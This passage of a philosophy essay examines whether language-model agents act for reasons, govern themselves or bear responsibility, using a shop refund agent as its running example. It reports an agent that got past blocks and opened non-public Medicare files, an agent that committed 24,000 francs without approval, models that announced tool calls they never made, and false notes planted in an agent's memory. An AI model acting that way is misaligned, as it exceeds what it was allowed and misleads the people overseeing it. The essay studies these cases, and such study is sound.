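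Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, doubt that any candidate is stable enough. They argue that we must be able to tell an agent apart from its surroundings, follow it through a single run, recognise it in another run, and describe it and its goals without contradiction. They say language models make this difficult because a model keeps no record of past exchanges, chooses its words partly at random, reacts strongly to small changes in wording, and receives all its information about the world as tokens.

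Their clearest example is a model that gives one reply to one prompt, with no memory or tools. The only evidence is a pair of texts, and nothing in them distinguishes an agent from the model or from the user's request. Including the earlier conversation in the prompt makes the replies more consistent, but then the apparent agent depends on whoever selects and edits that history. They think memory and tools don't remove the underlying problems, and they recommend measuring an agent's identity before, during and after deployment.

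These are good reasons not to assume that an agent running today will keep promises made yesterday. They matter less for a single refund. A system that refunds a duplicate in 88 per cent of runs may not be the same agent from one run to the next, but each run could still contain an agent that acted for a reason, since that agent needs to last only from the order lookup to the payment.

The intention to issue this refund is probably best attributed to one running instance, together with the parts of the scaffold that hold its notes and carry out its calls. Suppose an engineer replaces the model halfway through the complaint but keeps the context. The new model may well continue with the refund, just as some models in the stock-trading experiments continued with the drifted strategy they inherited. If she instead keeps the model but deletes the context and notes, nothing remains of the decision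 about order 4411. A particular intention therefore seems to depend more on the record of the run than on one set of weights.

### Patterns and causes

The remaining version of the objection is that agents copy human behaviour without its causes. Philosophers disagree about how much the causes matter. Dennett's view of goals is a form of *interpretationism*, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. It draws on a method of prediction he called the *intentional stance*, in which one assumes that the system has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, then predicts that it will act rationally on them. *Representationalism* instead says that beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, so behaviour alone can't establish that a system has them.

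Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation has to be accurate, apply in a wide range of circumstances and make predictions that are easy to work out. Saying that an apple wants to fall doesn't help us predict when it will. We can predict what ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, will say better by treating it as a table of stock responses than by saying it wants to help, and the table also explains its mistakes. Language models are different because a full explanation of their outputs would involve billions of weights and be too complicated for anyone to use.

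By these standards, the claim that the shop's agent wants to refund duplicate payments and believes this charge is a duplicate does fairly well. It predicts the lookup, the refund and the email, and that the agent won't issue a second refund when the customer repeats her complaint. An interpretationist would have to give up this claim if a simpler one predicted the agent's behaviour better, such as that it issues a refund whenever a customer sounds angry. Interpretationism therefore doesn't imply that everything that seems to have reasons has them.

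Representationalists think that even perfect predictions could mislead us. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its replies. It would talk as well as a person but have no more intelligence than a filing cabinet. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally like this, since they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. A more careful critic says that models do well on tasks close to their training examples and fail on unfamiliar ones. Checking this for the shop's agent would mean testing it on complaints unlike those it trained on, such as a duplicate charge split across two currencies.

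Learning by imitation is not itself a reason to deny an agent intentions. A new clerk may issue refunds at first by copying her colleagues, and later, once she understands the policy, because charges are duplicates. The test is whether the duplicate charge now controls what the agent does. Interpretationists would look for this in its behaviour across many situations, and representationalists would also look for an internal state that explains that behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect the network.

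### A single desire to chat

Frankish accepts a generous view like Dennett's but still concludes that chatbots do very little intentionally. He begins by granting them beliefs. In an informal test, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 several questions about the novelist Balzac. The best way to predict its answers was to suppose that it believed Balzac had married in Berdychiv. It could answer questions about where the bride had been that day and where an admirer called Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author married. The predictions weren't perfect, since in another trial it answered that he had married in Paris.

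Beliefs alone don't lead to action, so Frankish asks what a chatbot wants. People say things to inform, warn or persuade others, and they want to do so because they are social animals who need one another. Under the intentional stance, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and informing people wouldn't meet any need of a chatbot's. He compares the chatbot to a chess computer, which doesn't play for enjoyment or to pass the time, and whose moves are most simply explained by a desire to play chess.

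By analogy, Frankish proposes that a chatbot wants only to play the *chat game*. A player receives text from an unknown source and must reply with text that is cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. This one desire, together with the chatbot's many beliefs, predicts everything that a richer set of desires would. So when a chatbot says where Balzac married, it is only making a move in the game, not informing anyone. Making such moves is the one type of intentional action that Frankish allows it. He calls such systems "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have many beliefs but almost no desires.

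One could try to explain away human speech in the same way. Frankish replies that people do many things besides talking, and that we need to attribute a wider range of desires to them to explain how their words fit with the rest of their behaviour. For example, someone who says she is thirsty also walks to the tap, but the chat game includes no actions of that kind.

### From chatting to refunding

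Tool calls are moves of that kind. The model produces them as text, but their effects depend on the payment system, not on how cooperative they sound. Suppose the refund tool fails. A system that wanted only to chat well could write a clear, honest apology and stop. If the agent instead tries a bank transfer and then checks whether the money arrived, the desire to chat well is no longer a good predictor of its behaviour.

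A defender of Frankish could extend the game to include tool calls, so that the agent's only desire is to do well at whatever task it receives. But Frankish's account already allows instrumental desires, which a player has because they serve the desire to play. To predict the agent's next call, we would have to suppose that it wants to return 40 euros as part of the task and believes that the second charge is a duplicate. That desire and that belief together make up a primary reason. A clerk who returns duplicate payments only because it is her job still returns them intentionally. So the agent might have a single ultimate desire and still perform many types of intentional action.

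Frankish's point about needs doesn't rule out a tool-calling agent wanting a payment to reach a customer. Tools don't give the agent needs, but a chess computer has none either, and Frankish grants that it wants to play chess.

His description does fit the models that promised a reminder or announced a tool call and then never made the call. A convincing promise is a good move in the chat game even if the model never acts on it.

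The mistaken store credit could show which description fits the shop's agent, because an agent that wants only to chat well has no reason to do more than tell the customer about it.

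## What follows for autonomy

Suppose the shop's agent does return duplicate payments because they are duplicates. Its makers may also call it autonomous, but that word has two quite different meanings. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can run for a long time without human input, whereas philosophers call a person autonomous if she governs herself by ends she has made her own.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, place both kinds of autonomy on one spectrum, which runs from a car that drives itself to the full autonomy of some mature humans. The word "spectrum" is a little misleading, because a system can have a great deal of the first kind and none of the second. A program that compares a shop's payments with its orders every night and refunds any duplicate payment might run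 untouched for fifteen years. It would work alone for far longer than any language model agent, but it would have no view about whether duplicates should be refunded and no way of forming one. A new clerk whose manager approves every payment is the opposite case. She can't send any money on her own, but she may have thought hard about what kind of clerk she wants to be.

Learning alone doesn't let a system choose its own ends. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. It found moves that nobody had taught it, but it could only try to win, so it was independent only in how it pursued that goal.

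### Wanting a desire to win

Frankfurt's 1971 article "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" gives the best-known account of what it is to make a desire one's own. It begins from the fact that people have desires about their desires. The clerk, for example, wants the customer to stop shouting, but she may also want not to be moved by that desire when she decides on a refund. Frankfurt used the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to move one to act.

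Frankfurt illustrated this with three addicts who have the same craving. The first wants to act on his desire to stop, so when he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him against his own will. The second has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called him a *wanton*, and thought that animals and small children are wantons too. The third is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the craving if it faded. He may be no more able to resist than the others, but he acts on a desire he endorses.

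Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is only one more desire. If the clerk's wish for quiet isn't truly her own, it is unclear why her wish about that wish would be, and adding a third level only raises the same question again. Formosa and colleagues describe another difficulty, which is that someone who grew up under oppression may sincerely endorse desires that the oppression caused. Some philosophers therefore set conditions on how a person acquired her values as well as on how she reflects on them.

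Bratman answers Watson by appealing to policies, which are intentions that cover many occasions, such as always wearing a seat belt. A *self-governing policy* settles which considerations a person will give weight to in her own reasoning. The clerk might have a policy of giving no weight to how loudly a customer complains. Bratman thought that such a policy represents where she stands because, like her other plans, it ties her thinking and conduct together over time, and because she has no other policy that conflicts with it. This improves on Frankfurt's view, because a person can easily have two opposed second-order desires and be settled on neither. It doesn't help much with oppression, which can instil policies as well as desires.

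### What could play these parts in an agent

The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the scaffold puts at the start of the context. If the shop writes "give no weight to how angry the customer is" there, that sentence states the clerk's policy. The fact that the shop wrote it doesn't by itself prevent the agent from adopting it, because a clerk can also adopt a rule she first read in the staff handbook. Whether the policy is the agent's own depends on how the agent treats it. An agent that had adopted the rule might apply it to flattery as well as anger, and might point out the conflict if a later instruction told it to pay angry customers first. If replacing the sentence with its opposite simply reversed the agent's behaviour, the policy would belong to whoever edits the prompt.

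Trained dispositions carry over from one conversation to the next. Training can also give a model one disposition that restrains another, such as a habit of checking its own tendency to agree with customers. Frankfurt's account requires more than restraint. A boiler's cut-off switch overrides its thermostat, but the boiler has no attitude towards overheating. The agent would need a representation of its tendency to give in to angry customers *as* a motive to be resisted, and that representation would have to cause the resistance. The model that behaved better after being trained to state ethical principles when interrupted comes fairly close, but the researchers decided what it should reflect on.

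Rules that the agent writes for itself are the most interesting candidate. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes an early example, a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on ChatGPT. Each inhabitant started with a paragraph about its job, character and relationships. It kept a record of what it did and saw, and summarised that record a few times per simulated day. An inhabitant that had often done musical things might write "I like music", which then influenced what it did next.

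"I like music" is closer to a description than a policy. But suppose the shop's agent refunds a shouting customer, learns that the shop had charged him only once, and writes in its memory file "anger is not evidence of a duplicate". If later runs load this note and customers' anger stops affecting refunds as a result, the note functions as a self-governing policy.

A later run may be unable to tell whether an earlier run wrote the note or a customer found a way to insert it. Engineers could exploit this to test an agent's autonomy by planting the rule "customers who shout are usually right". An agent that obeys the rule is merely following its file, while one that checks it against past orders, finds it false and deletes it is governing itself to some extent, although it still relies on other standards it hasn't examined.

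### Goals that come from someone else

Many people would object that nothing is up to the agent, because its task comes from a user, its rules from a business and everything else from training. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium where the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued similarly. He granted that AI agents interact with and adapt to their surroundings, but said that others assign their goals, whereas an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own. Another speaker, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, drew on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of purpose within themselves, and artefacts, which get their purposes from outside.

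An agent that follows instructions it didn't choose may still act for reasons, just as a clerk who follows a refund policy she didn't choose can still refund a customer because he was charged twice. Instructions also leave a lot undecided. Chai and Railton point out that nobody could use a driverless taxi if passengers had to specify every action along the way. Similarly, an agent told to "deal with this complaint" has to work out whether the charge is a duplicate, and what to do if the bank has already reversed it.

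The objection has more force against autonomy, but it can't rest only on where the goals came from. People don't choose their first ends. A baby wants food and company without having decided to, and it would need an earlier end to choose between first ends. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accept that something has to set any system in motion, whether a programmer or, figuratively, mother nature. In their example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from its peers to crack things open with a stone, then tries to crack open objects it has never seen them try. According to Facal, Jeff Sebo warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whom biology and upbringing continue to shape.

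Still, the clerk can reject the ends she was given. She can judge the job by what she cares about outside the shop, and she can argue that the policy is unfair, or resign. This ability starts early. Chai and Railton cite research in which, from the age of three or four, children across a range of cultures begin to resist requests from adults that they see as harmful or unfair.

Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people formed by oppression, because training imposes values on the systems and they can't critically revise them. Every child has values imposed on them to some degree, so the argument depends on the claim that AI systems can't revise theirs, which the paper asserts more than it demonstrates. Models do sometimes refuse instructions. An agent might decline to tell a customer that refunds take 30 days when they take three, in which case the shop's goals don't ultimately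 determine what the agent does.

However, the standard behind that refusal came from training, and an autonomous agent would have to be able to question that standard too. A model can write a thoughtful criticism of its training, but this ordinarily doesn't change its weights. Its developer can retrain it to have different values without convincing it of anything. Parents and employers also heavily influence children and employees, but they mostly have to work through what those people already believe and care about.

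### A history of one's own, or a life to maintain

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil try to define where agency begins without requiring life or consciousness. They distinguish being *self-driven*, which is autonomy in the engineer's sense, from being *self-governing*, which means acting on rules one has made for oneself. They place the threshold for agency between the two, at what they call *authentic* action. An agent's actions must depend on its own accessible history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment, and must in turn change all three. The agent must also be able to form new goals as it acts.

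Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that, by this standard, the language model systems of 2024 were not yet agents in the real world. Coscientist, which used GPT-4 to search the web, read documentation, write code and run chemistry equipment, could carry out a reaction after one short request. But it could use only those four tools, and it started from scratch after each experiment. The inhabitants of the simulated town did have histories. One of them held a Valentine's party and invited nine others. Three of those nine passed the invitation on, and some of those invited changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that the inhabitants meet the standard inside their simulation, and that an agent with memory like theirs and tools like Coscientist's might meet it in the real world.

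An agent that keeps notes between tasks and writes new tools for itself would now come close to the threshold, but it is less clear what meeting it would prove. The researchers prompted the host with the idea of a party, and most of the new goals in these examples are means to old ones. Someone else can also shape an agent's history. If a customer plants false notes in the shop agent's memory, the agent's later refunds will depend on its individual history but still result from manipulation, which authenticity is supposed to exclude.

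Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set a different kind of threshold in *Transforming Agency*. They hold that an agent must produce or sustain itself as a distinct individual, get its norms from that process, and be the main source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and internal chemistry, sugar is good for it because it would fall apart without food, and it adjusts its own course. They think mental life can also meet the conditions, through a network of habits that a person maintains by acting on them.

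They conclude that a language model is *automatic*, meaning that it operates without supervision, but not autonomous. People maintain it and chose the error score that its norms come from. They accept that it partly meets the third condition when tools and memory let its output shape what it does next. Some of their evidence is now dated. They say that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but models trained in long reasoning often stop to correct themselves, although some of that checking happens after the answer has settled.

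Barandiaran and Almendros's main argument, which doesn't depend on this, is that nothing can go well or badly for a system that has no existence of its own to maintain. That may be true, but an agent can have an aim without having anything at stake in it. They also acknowledge that their verdict depends on their theory. They agree that if thinking is drawing inferences from representations of the world, as many philosophers have held, it is hard to deny that language models are agents.

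### A thermostat, a chatbot and the shop's agent

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes each system by a profile with five dimensions instead of setting a single threshold for agency. *Goal-directedness* means seeking or maintaining some state despite disturbances, and its higher level requires comparing the expected value of possible actions. *Autonomy* means starting to act without someone else's prompt, and its higher level also requires relying more on what the system has learned than on what its designer built in. *Efficacy* means affecting the world without a human in between. The other two dimensions are long-term planning and *intentionality*, Dung's term for the capacity to act for reasons.

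Dung doesn't discuss thermostats, but the profile is easy to apply to one.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: it keeps bringing the room back to 20 degrees | Minimal: supposing that it aims at a good reply helps to predict its text | Higher, if it tries a bank transfer when the refund tool fails |
| Autonomy | Minimal: it switches the heating on by itself but learns nothing | None: it waits for a prompt | Minimal, if the scaffold starts it whenever a complaint arrives |
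| Direct impact on the world | High, within one room | None: a person has to act on what it writes | Low while a clerk supervises and corrects it, higher if nobody does |
| Long-term planning | None | Some, if reinforcement has taught it to take useful intermediate steps | Several steps, with less reliability on long tasks |
| Acting for reasons | None | Open | Open, but easier to test |

Some of these entries are debatable. Dung counts a system as goal-directed only if it pursues a state in many kinds of situation, and a strict reader could say that a thermostat does so in just one. The thermostat would then score zero on all five dimensions, because Dung holds that the other four presuppose some goal-directedness. The shop agent's autonomy depends on whether the scaffold is part of the agent. If it isn't, the model waits for a prompt just as the chatbot does. Payments are hard to place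 on the scale of direct impact, where acting in a virtual world scores low and acting on the physical world scores high.

The thermostat scores higher than the chatbot on both autonomy and direct impact. This is sensible if the aim is to identify which system can act while nobody is watching, and Dung argues that these two dimensions, together with goals and planning, matter for how dangerous an AI system could be. But it confirms that "autonomy" in this profile is close to the engineer's sense. Chai and Railton use the word similarly. Autonomy is the last of the seven capacities they list, and they define it as the capacity to exercise the other six (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and learning) without external control. On their account, even a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room has some claim to be an agent.

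Dung's profile includes self-governance under acting for reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons *as* reasons, then endorse or reject them. The beliefs need not be exactly like human ones, but the system must be able to combine them flexibly with one another and with different motives, and revise them when it gets new evidence. Dung leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without this reflection. Arpaly and Schroeder's argument about deliberation suggests that it could. A clerk who stops to ask whether duplicates are a good reason for refunds, and changes how she works as a result, has started to govern herself. The profile would be more useful for assessing the shop's agent if it separated the ability to act for reasons from the ability to reflect on them, because an engineer might find good evidence of the first and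 none of the second.

### Whether self-governing agents would be welcome

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that it may be better to build only self-driven systems, which can do useful work while people keep their safeguards in place. Chai and Railton are less sure that this is safe, because a system under its user's complete control is only as safe as the user, who may be malicious. People don't raise children simply to obey whichever adult is nearest, and Chai and Railton want agents, too, to have enough independent judgement to apply basic ethical principles themselves. But they warn that greater autonomy brings greater uncertainty, because AI systems lack the social emotions that evolution gave humans. The shop example supports both sides, since the owner would want the agent to refuse a manager who tells it to cheat customers, but not to rewrite a refund policy it has come to disagree with.

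Autonomy might also affect what people owe to such a system. Philosophers call something a *moral patient* if others can have duties towards it for its own sake. A bear is a moral patient because it can suffer, although nobody blames it for stealing food. Formosa and colleagues raise the possibility, without claiming to prove it, that AI could produce the reverse case: a system that deliberates about right and wrong in a limited way but isn't a moral patient, because it isn't conscious and so can't register whether its interests are promoted or frustrated. Dung notes that other philosophers think some form of agency could be enough for moral status without consciousness, perhaps the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them. If they are right, what people owe to an agent could depend on whether it governs itself or only runs for a long time.

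### Why autonomy needs reasons first

Someone can act for a reason without being autonomous. Frankfurt's reluctant addict wants relief and believes the drug will provide it, and this belief and desire cause him to take it in the ordinary way. But he isn't governing himself, because he is acting on a desire he wants to lose. Formosa and colleagues borrow another example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, of a man trapped in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. He may drink it now because he is thirsty, which is a good reason, but his options are too limited for him to be directing his own life. So even conclusive evidence that the shop's agent refunds charges because they are duplicates would not show that it is autonomous.

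Autonomy depends on acting for reasons. A second-order volition is about which desire should move a person to act, so someone whom no desire ever moves has nothing for it to be about. A self-governing policy settles which considerations to treat as reasons, so it cannot guide a system that never acts on considerations. If the word "duplicate" makes a refund more likely only by association, a rule in the agent's memory about which facts should count can at most add another association. Anandi Hattiangadi told the symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions at all. If that is right, nothing in them could govern or be governed.

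Most accounts of autonomy treat self-governance as something an agent does with reasons it can already act on. An exception is the biological kind of autonomy that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, which a bacterium has without acting for any reason. On the other accounts, if experiments showed that an agent's tool calls don't depend on the relevant considerations, that would count against its autonomy as well as against its acting for reasons. Evidence that the calls do depend on them would still leave open whether the agent has made any of its goals its own.

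## What follows for responsibility

If the shop's agent refunds 40 euros to the wrong customer, it has caused a loss, much as a burst pipe causes a flood. The refund can also be criticized for breaking the shop's rules, just as a calculator's answer can be criticized for being wrong. Neither judgment requires the agent to have had a reason.

Being *answerable* requires more. A clerk is answerable for a refund if others can fairly ask why she made it and expect her to defend her reason or withdraw it. She may also be liable to blame or sanction, meaning that resentment, a fine or dismissal would be fair. Someone can be answerable without deserving blame. If the clerk paid the wrong customer because the accounts department had mixed up two records, she has a good answer, and nobody should hold the mistake against her.

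### An agent in a government portal

A case from 2026 involves all of these. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards on public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

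OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company told the government only on 10 September, in an email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend".

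On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said OpenAI had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but now thought it should have told those affected much sooner. The agent caused the breach, and what it did was open to criticism, but the company answered for it. Kwon showed what being answerable involves by giving the company's reason for the delay and conceding that it was not good enough.

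### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave one of the best-known accounts of the control that moral responsibility requires. They drew on a kind of example that Frankfurt invented. Suppose someone has secretly put a device in the clerk's brain that will make her steal 40 euros if she shows any sign of hesitating. She steals the money without hesitating, so the device does nothing. She could not have avoided the theft, but she still seems responsible for it.

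Fischer and Ravizza concluded that responsibility requires *guidance control*, not the ability to do otherwise. An agent has guidance control when the process that actually produces the action, which they called the *mechanism*, is the agent's own and responds to reasons. The clerk's mechanism is her ordinary deliberation, and the device isn't part of it.

A mechanism responds to reasons well enough if it meets two conditions. First, it must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. A clerk who thought a bank reversal of 40 euros was a reason not to pay, but saw nothing wrong with paying after a reversal of 50, would fail this condition. Second, there must be at least one possible situation in which the mechanism would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza made the second condition weaker because weak-willed people are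 still responsible when they recognise good reasons and ignore them.

Engineers can test whether the shop's agent meets the first condition by varying the order record, the bank's response and the harm a refund would do. The second condition needs adjusting, because an agent that samples its output may decline a refund by chance in 2 per cent of runs, whatever the record shows. Refusals count towards meeting this condition only if they become more common when there is a reason to refuse.

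It is less likely that the mechanism is the agent's own. For Fischer and Ravizza, people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them, which requires seeing, on the basis of evidence, that their choices have effects and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. A model can write "I take full responsibility", but training can produce that sentence whether or not the model sees itself this way. Critics of the condition object that a person who never saw herself as responsible would then escape responsibility, which seems wrong. If they are right, failing this condition is a weaker reason to excuse the agent than it first appears.

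### Keshet's argument

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models cannot be morally responsible for anything. His claim is about transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent whose actions express its commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own.
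3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformers have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity, so they lack free will in this sense.

He supports the first premise by comparing someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The premise fits carelessness less well, because a customer may fairly blame a clerk who forgets to pay her refund, even though forgetting expresses no commitment. The premise is more plausible if it means that a responsible agent must be *capable* of commitments, whether or not each of its actions expresses one.

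The second premise combines two ideas. The first is that intrinsic intentionality, unlike derived intentionality, doesn't depend on outside interpretation. The second, which Keshet adds, is that an intrinsically intentional state must mean something to the subject who has it. An internal state that training strengthened because it tracked duplicate charges might meet the first requirement without the second. The second does seem relevant to blame, because criticism can't matter to a system if nothing means anything to it. But Keshet doesn't say how to tell whether a state means something to its subject. He says that a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, whereas a thermometer with a wrong reading is only malfunctioning. It is hard to classify an agent with the thermometer if it reads a second record, writes that its earlier claim was false and tries to recover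 the payment.

The third premise adds little, since the conclusion follows from the other three. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth. Keshet is right that picking a token at random is not making a choice, but nobody needs to claim that it is, and greedy decoding involves no random pick. He also describes models as learning to predict human text and sampling their own output only after training, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where an agent is trained on its own runs. He also appeals to Harnad's symbol grounding problem, but the shop agent's contact with real charges partly answers it.

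Keshet replies to four objections in an appendix. One is that we can usefully treat a system as having beliefs and desires. He answers that doing so only helps us predict the system. This answer will satisfy representationalists but not interpretationists. Another objection comes from *functionalism*, the view that a state is a belief or an intention because of its causal role. He answers that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. Functionalists could agree, since their view also concerns what happens between input and output.

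Compatibilists hold that free will requires only the right kind of causes. He replies that statistical correlations, rather than responsiveness to reasons, govern a transformer's behaviour. But both can be true of one system, since connections between neurons govern the clerk's behaviour and she responds to reasons through them. Experiments can test whether a network's learned correlations likewise let it respond to reasons when it handles duplicate charges, and the results so far are mixed.

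His last reply is the strongest. Models write sophisticated moral arguments, but a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being bound by either statement. Models can sometimes tell their own words from words that someone else inserted, so they have some access to what they produced, but this doesn't show that they will stand by it later. Within one conversation, an engineer could point out a contradiction and see whether the agent's later calls change. The agent ordinarily keeps no memory between conversations, so it has no earlier statements to stand by in a new one.

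### Commitments that survive pressure

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, agrees that responsibility depends on commitment but thinks an AI system could have enough of it. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to read beliefs and desires from a network, so he proposes a behavioural test.

A commitment to a norm is more than a tendency to follow it. Someone committed to refunding only duplicates will sometimes make mistakes but is prepared to accept criticism and do better. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system has such a commitment if and only if it has a *meta-reflective capacity*: when its limitations change, it changes its strategy and continues to do as well as those limitations allow. To test for this capacity, an experimenter chooses a goal, makes it harder or easier to achieve, and observes the system's response.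 For a language model, a misleading message can count as a new limitation. In his example, GPT-3 answered that 3 + 3 is 6 but changed its answer to 7 when a user "corrected" it, while GPT-4 kept the right answer. He takes this as a sign of a limited but real commitment to rational norms.

The test also ranks some commitments by strength. Let $F_A$ be the set of limitations under which system $A$ stops doing as well as it could. Then $A$ is more strongly committed than $B$ if

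$$F_A \subsetneq F_B$$

so that $B$ fails wherever $A$ does and in at least one other case. Suppose one shop agent stops checking for duplicates only when its context is nearly full, and another also stops when a customer insists. The first is more committed. If a third agent stops only when a customer insists, nobody can rank it against the first.

An accountable system's commitments may have limits, but only of kinds that people are willing to excuse or forgive. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is dangerously overtaking her has an excuse. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. If she repeatedly drives drunk, she is not competent to drive and should lose it. Fleig-Goldstein thinks the distinction depends mainly on whether the driver could reasonably have improved. He takes a language model's inability to correct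 an error after someone has pointed it out as a sign that it is not competent. He thinks people still have to decide how to classify many other strange AI failures.

He accepts that, on this account, a smart toaster that fetched and ordered its own bread would be committed to toasting, though too weakly to be a responsible agent. A greater difficulty is that the test measures persistence in a goal, which may not amount to accepting a norm. He says that observing the capacity logically entails a commitment, but this holds only if the capacity is sufficient for commitment, which is the point in dispute.

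The Medicare agent kept looking for figures after one agency's site had blocked it and the portal had refused it certain information, so the test would credit it with some commitment to finding them. It showed much less commitment to staying where it was allowed. The breach alone doesn't show whether the agent could learn from correction, which would determine whether its failure was forgivable or a sign of incompetence.

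### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. The maker of an ordinary program can, in principle, meet this condition. But when a machine changes its own behaviour through experience, neither its maker nor its operator may be able to predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them. It isn't appropriate to blame the machine either, so nobody is responsible for any harm it causes.

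One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the result. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park doesn't know whom it will bite. A shop that gives an agent unlimited access to its bank account can't know which payment will go wrong, but it can know that one might. This closes much of the gap but not all of it, because a company can take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm.

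Another reply is that the law can require a company to pay for harm without finding it at fault. This compensates the victim, but John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that it may leave a *retribution gap*, because people want to blame someone who deserves it and there may be no such person. Whether that is a loss depends on how much one values retribution. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several gaps, including in blame and public accountability, so a remedy for one may leave the others open.

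In the Medicare case the gap seems small, because OpenAI chose to let an agent without the usual safeguards work on the open internet. OpenAI probably did not foresee that the agent would enter this particular portal, and its agents' attack on Hugging Face came only in July. The delay in telling the government leaves no gap, because people at OpenAI decided when and where to send the email.

### Law without the agent's intentions

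Much of the law depends on what someone intended. In 2024 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin pointed out that companies could therefore avoid liability by using AI systems, if the systems have no intentions. They proposed treating such systems as *risky agents without intentions*. The law would hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care to reduce the risk of harm, so that replacing a human agent with a program would not reduce the care they owe.

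This approach works equally well if AI systems turn out to have intentions. If the shop's agent libels a customer, a court can ask whether the shop took reasonable precautions without deciding what the agent meant. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a Californian law with a similar effect, which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself.

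Yao also asks how courts should divide liability between a user and a developer, and bases the answer on Bratman's theory of *shared cooperative activity*. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they do so together, and their plans are compatible. They respond to each other, stay with the job as long as the other does, and both know all this. Yao denies that current AI systems meet these conditions but thinks they seem to users to meet them. The conditions can then help identify where the apparent cooperation broke down.

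In one of Yao's cases, which the *New York Times* reported in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed without his approval that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the methods the contractor chooses. Liability may instead fall on the developer or deployer if that party let the agent make financial commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation.

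Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal to an employee on a *frolic*, the legal term for a serious departure from the job. An employer isn't liable for what an employee does on a frolic, and by analogy the user isn't liable for what the agent does. The developer is liable for a defective design. If a person acts on an agent's advice, as lawyers did in 2023 when they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, liability depends partly on whether the system made its uncertainty clear.

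Yao would have courts sort cases by reading the agent's log and asking whether a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connects the harmful step to the user's goal. Courts then don't have to speculate about the network, but they still have to consider the agent's reasons to some extent, because they are asking what the step was for. A stated subgoal may be only a rationalisation, so courts should give more weight to the calls, which the scaffold records, than to the agent's account of them. In the Medicare case they would probably find an unauthorised means to an authorised goal, since the agent was looking for health figures. OpenAI was both developer and user, so there was little responsibility to divide between the two roles.

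| Question | Does it depend on the agent's reasons? |
|---|---|
| Did the shop take reasonable care in deploying the agent? | No, it depends on what the shop should have foreseen and checked |
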